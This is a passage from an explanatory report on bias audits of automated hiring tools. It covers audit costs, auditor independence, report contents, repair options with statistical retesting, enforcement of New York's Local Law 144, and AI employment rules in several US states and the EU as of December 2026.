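The hourly rate affects the total cost most. If auditors, experts and staff cost $250 an hour instead of $120, the total rises to about $33,000 for the narrow test and $267,000 for the full audit. The price of model calls matters much less. A model that reasons at length before answering could cost ten times as much per call, which would add about $740 to the narrow test and $31,500 to the full audit.

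Cleaning the records is the hardest item to predict. If cleaning took 90% of the time spent on records, which is close to what the government auditor described, it would take 720 hours instead of 200 and add $62,400 to the cost. A deployer can reduce that risk by having the auditor inspect a sample of the records before they agree on a price.

A deployer that can't afford the full audit should usually start by analysing its own records if it has good group labels, or by running the narrow test if it doesn't. Later audits should cost less, because the team can reuse its code and some of its cases.

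### Independence when the client pays

New York's law requires an auditor with no financial interest in the tool or the employer, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. The external auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed hoped for continuing work, often as consultants, and some interviewees doubted that their work was true auditing. Several auditors also built models to reduce bias and let the client choose which model and threshold to use.

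The Ada Lovelace Institute found firms selling four services: preparing a company for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone had done the audit properly. It recommends keeping these roles separate, because otherwise a firm could judge fixes it had advised on.

A contract can remove some of the pressure on the auditor if the client agrees to pay a fixed fee whatever the result, let the auditor choose the test cases, and not buy repair work from the same firm. The client still chooses the auditor, though. Having a regulator or industry body assign auditors from an approved list would protect independence better, but someone would have to decide who belongs on the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to accountancy, where a public register shows who may audit company accounts.

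### Qualifications and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to an international rule for AI auditors. According to ISO (2025), the international standards body, it applies to organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI. The published contents list of ISO/IEC 42006 includes sections on conflicts of interest, staff competence and how long an audit should take.

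These rules address weaknesses in the market, but certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is a review of management, closer to the one at AstraZeneca than to a bias audit. A certifier may be competent at reviewing management without having staff who can analyse selection rates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification market as new, so many certifiers will have only a short track record to examine.

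A deployer can check an auditor's skills by supplying invented decision records with known faults. For example, the records could contain a large gap between groups in one job that disappears when all the jobs are pooled, and omit race for a fifth of the applicants. A competent auditor should find the gap and work out how much the missing race data could change the result.

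## Publishing the results and fixing the system

Even a competent auditor's findings can mislead readers if the published report leaves out which version of the tool the auditor tested, on whom, and how precise the results are. New York's rules leave much of this open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular months, if they disclose the choice. There is also no settled way to explain technical results to the public.

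### What a usable report contains

This table gives the main contents of a report on an imaginary tool that screens applicants for sales jobs:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Version 3.2, with the employer's instructions of January 5, 2026 and a cut-off score of 70 |
| Data | All 2,140 applications for sales jobs from January to June 2026, from the employer's own records |
| Selection rates | 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%) passed |
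| Impact ratio | 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Missing labels | 140 applicants didn't state their sex, and 35 of them passed. Depending on who they were, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Paired test | 1,960 pairs made from these applications, differing only in the name. The man's version passed 2.0 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4) |
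| Gaps in coverage | The auditor didn't test race, age, disability, other jobs, or what recruiters did with the scores |
| Independence | The employer chose and paid the auditor, and the auditor chose the test cases |

The report should also include a few complete test cases, so that recruiters and applicants can judge whether the cases are realistic. The auditor should keep the rest private so that developers can't tune the tool to them.

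A "passed" label leaves out nearly all of this. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an auditor who declares a pass has chosen the standard. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.86, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 1.16. A vendor that tested 200,000 people, and so had a much narrower interval, could use the same label.

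An applicant aged 60 might also assume that a tool that "passed a bias audit" treats older people fairly, although New York's law doesn't require auditors to test for age. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate these audits. The problems they encountered included the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data. A client that wants to advertise its result in one sentence could say that version 3.2 passed 21% of women and 30% of men who applied for sales jobs in early 2026.

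### Choosing a repair

The right fix depends on the cause of the gap. In the imaginary report, women passed 9 percentage points less often than men, but the name accounted for only about 2 of those points in the paired test. Making the tool ignore names would raise the women's pass rate to about 23% and the ratio to 0.77, still below 0.8. The rest of the gap could come from proxies for gender or from real differences in qualifications, so someone who knows the job has to examine what the tool rewards.

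Changing the cut-off is the quickest repair. Suppose the tool's scores would give these results:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 4 points | 0.60 |
| 70 | 300 | 210 | 9 points | 0.70 |
| 60 | 600 | 510 | 9 points | 0.85 |

Lowering the cut-off to 60 brings the ratio above 0.8, but the gap is still 9 points and the employer has to interview more than twice as many people. If it hires the same number as before, the disadvantage may reappear at the interview stage. Lowering the cut-off only for women would close the gap, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. For a tool that flags suspects, a stricter threshold protects innocent people but misses more real cases, as the face-matching tests showed.

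New instructions are nearly as easy to try, but they often fail, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. They can even widen the gap, as they did in most of Wang and colleagues' teams of medical models.

Changing the data can move the bias to another group. When Amsterdam reweighted its training cases, for example, the bias moved to parents. Deleting a field, such as gaps in employment, could help women who took time off to raise children. But it makes the tool less accurate if the field predicts performance, and other fields may still act as proxies for the deleted one.

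A deployer can also switch to another model, but the old results won't apply to it, and it may be worse, as DeepSeek's was in Facchini's investment test. Editing a model's internal calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did, requires access that most deployers don't have.

Human review reduces a disparity only slightly if the reviewers mostly agree with the tool. If reviewers in the imaginary case overturned a tenth of the rejections in each group, 370 men and 289 women would pass, and the ratio would rise only to 0.78. Reviewers may also be biased themselves, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) includes a useful definition of meaningful review. It requires a reviewer who has the training and authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the tool's output, and does not default to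 that output. A deployer can check the last condition by recording how often reviewers disagree with the tool in each group.

Withdrawing the system ends the harm it causes, but people still have to make the decisions, and the process it replaced may be no fairer. The deployer should measure how fair that process is before returning to it.

None of these repairs helps applicants whom the tool has already rejected. If the employer lowered the cut-off to 60, it could also go back through its records and invite the 300 men and 300 women who scored between 60 and 69.

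### Testing the repair on new cases

A repair can appear to work by chance. Suppose a developer tries ten new wordings of the instructions on 1,960 pairs, and every wording leaves the true gap at 2 points. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the ten will typically be about 0.9 points, so the developer will seem to have halved the gap. On new pairs, the measured gap for the chosen wording would probably be about 2 points again.

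The retest also has to be large enough to detect a remaining gap. If an auditor finds no gap in 500 new pairs, and a tenth of pairs get different answers, the confidence interval still runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, so the original 2-point gap could still be there. If the repair has removed the gap, the auditor needs about 6,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool favours men by less than 1 point, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

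The retest should include groups that had no gap before and measure the tool's accuracy. The auditor should then check real decisions, because Amsterdam's corrected model did well in the city's test but showed new gaps in the live pilot.

### Whether audits change behaviour

The best-known evidence that publicity leads companies to fix their products comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study named three products that guessed people's gender from photographs, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. Raji and Buolamwini retested all three for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which the first study hadn't tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

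This suggests that naming the companies worked, but nobody had given Amazon's and Kairos's products the same test earlier, so they may also have been improving. The follow-up also reused the original photographs, so the named companies could have improved their results on those photographs more than on faces in general.

Later evidence is more limited and less encouraging. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, reports that after three years New York City had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its own government should use AI. Those recommendations concerned governance, not measured bias. There seems to be no equivalent of the 2019 follow-up for hiring tools. Researchers could compare a tool's published impact ratios from year to year, but the effects of changes in the jobs or employers covered could easily be mistaken for a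 fix to the tool.

A company under audit can also respond by fixing the problem quietly, disputing the method or dropping the product. To find out which happened, an auditor has to plan a second test before publishing the results of the first.

### Enforcement in New York

New York City's law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool in three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, even if the score often decides who gets an interview.

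In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had published an audit, and 13 had published the notice that applicants are supposed to see. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see whether an employer uses a tool or how much weight it gives the tool's score. Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with bad results could decide that the law didn't apply to them.

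The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 reported that enforcement was ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt from a firm that sells AI audits.

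The true level of violations could be much lower, because the 17 were only potential violations and several may have come from the same company. It could also be much higher. The review covered 32 companies whose published audits had been found by researchers at Cornell University or the American Civil Liberties Union, so it left out employers that used a tool and published nothing. Those employers are probably the larger problem.

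The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test it, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help only a little, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved, let alone whether it needed an audit.

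In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this point is weak because it had barely looked for them. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office, check whether employers repeat their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller listed.

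The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. His early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. It is unclear whether these changes have led to any penalties under the hiring law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

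### The law in December 2026

Few other governments have copied New York's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the new rules in Illinois and Connecticut, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares those in California and Colorado. The table also includes the EU, which in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so papers that give August 2026 as the starting date are out of date.

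| Place | Rules and starting date | Independent bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Audits of hiring and promotion tools, since July 2023 | Required every year |
| Illinois | A ban on employers' use of AI with discriminatory effects or of postcodes as proxies, and a duty to notify employees, since January 1, 2026 | Not required |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation, correction of wrong data and human review, from January 1, 2027 | Not required |
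| California | Notice, access to information, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal, from January 1, 2027 | Not required |
| Connecticut | Notice to applicants and employees, from October 1, 2027 | Not required, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing |
| European Union | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 | Not required for most uses, because providers assess their own compliance |

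Colorado's earlier law was stricter and would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the legislature dropped these requirements before they took effect. The replacement still helps auditors. A developer must tell deployers about updates likely to affect a tool's outputs and keep version records for three years. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name and version number. Contracts can't shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto another, with an exception for developers whose tools deployers use in unintended ways.

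Enforcement could be weak in Colorado too. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Colorado's law covers more tools than New York's, because a tool's output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would presume that the output meets this test whenever a decision-maker reviewed it and made a decision that agreed with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion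 independently. That is true, and the draft lets companies rebut the presumption. A deployer could provide good evidence by hiding the score from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers make about the same decisions with and without the score, it probably has little influence.

In California, employers don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that the tool works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. An employer that relies on this exception without a bias audit may struggle to prove that it applies.

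Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 an executive order made enforcing rules against disparate impact a low priority for agencies. More than a year later, the Justice Department rejected the federal hiring guidelines. Applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two current cases. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether scoring applicants triggers the disclosure duties in consumer reporting law.

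### Mandatory audits and false assurance

The main argument for mandatory audits is that companies have the records and little reason to share them. Only 18 of the 391 employers in the student investigation had published an audit even with a law in force, and a voluntary system would probably produce fewer. Even bad audits are useful to researchers once they are public. Gerchick and colleagues could expose missing data and random test scores in New York only because the law made employers publish their reports.

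The argument against weak audits is that people may trust a tool for passing a test that even a biased tool would probably pass. Suppose 20 of every 100 tools are seriously biased. A good audit catches 16 of those and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 fair tools. Of the 80 tools that pass, 4 are biased, or 5%. A weak audit catches only 4 of the biased tools and also fails 4 fair ones. Of the 92 that pass, 16 are biased, or 17%, which is only slightly better than the 20% a buyer would face with no audit. A buyer who trusts both audits equally will probably do too little monitoring of tools that passed the weak one. Laws like Connecticut's increase this risk if courts give weight to a test without examining its quality.

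Higher fines alone wouldn't solve New York's problem. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $547,500 a year for one violation, so even with a 1-in-280 chance of having to pay it, the expected fine would exceed the $1,950 price of an audit. Employers who publish nothing may believe they are exempt or that the city will never check. Some may fear that a low ratio would help rejected applicants sue them.

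Mandatory audits are still worth having if the regulator can see which employers have avoided them and check the quality of the audits that were done. New York could require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why the law doesn't apply. It could then check a random sample of both. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems by reviewing just 32 companies, so a yearly check on that scale should be affordable.
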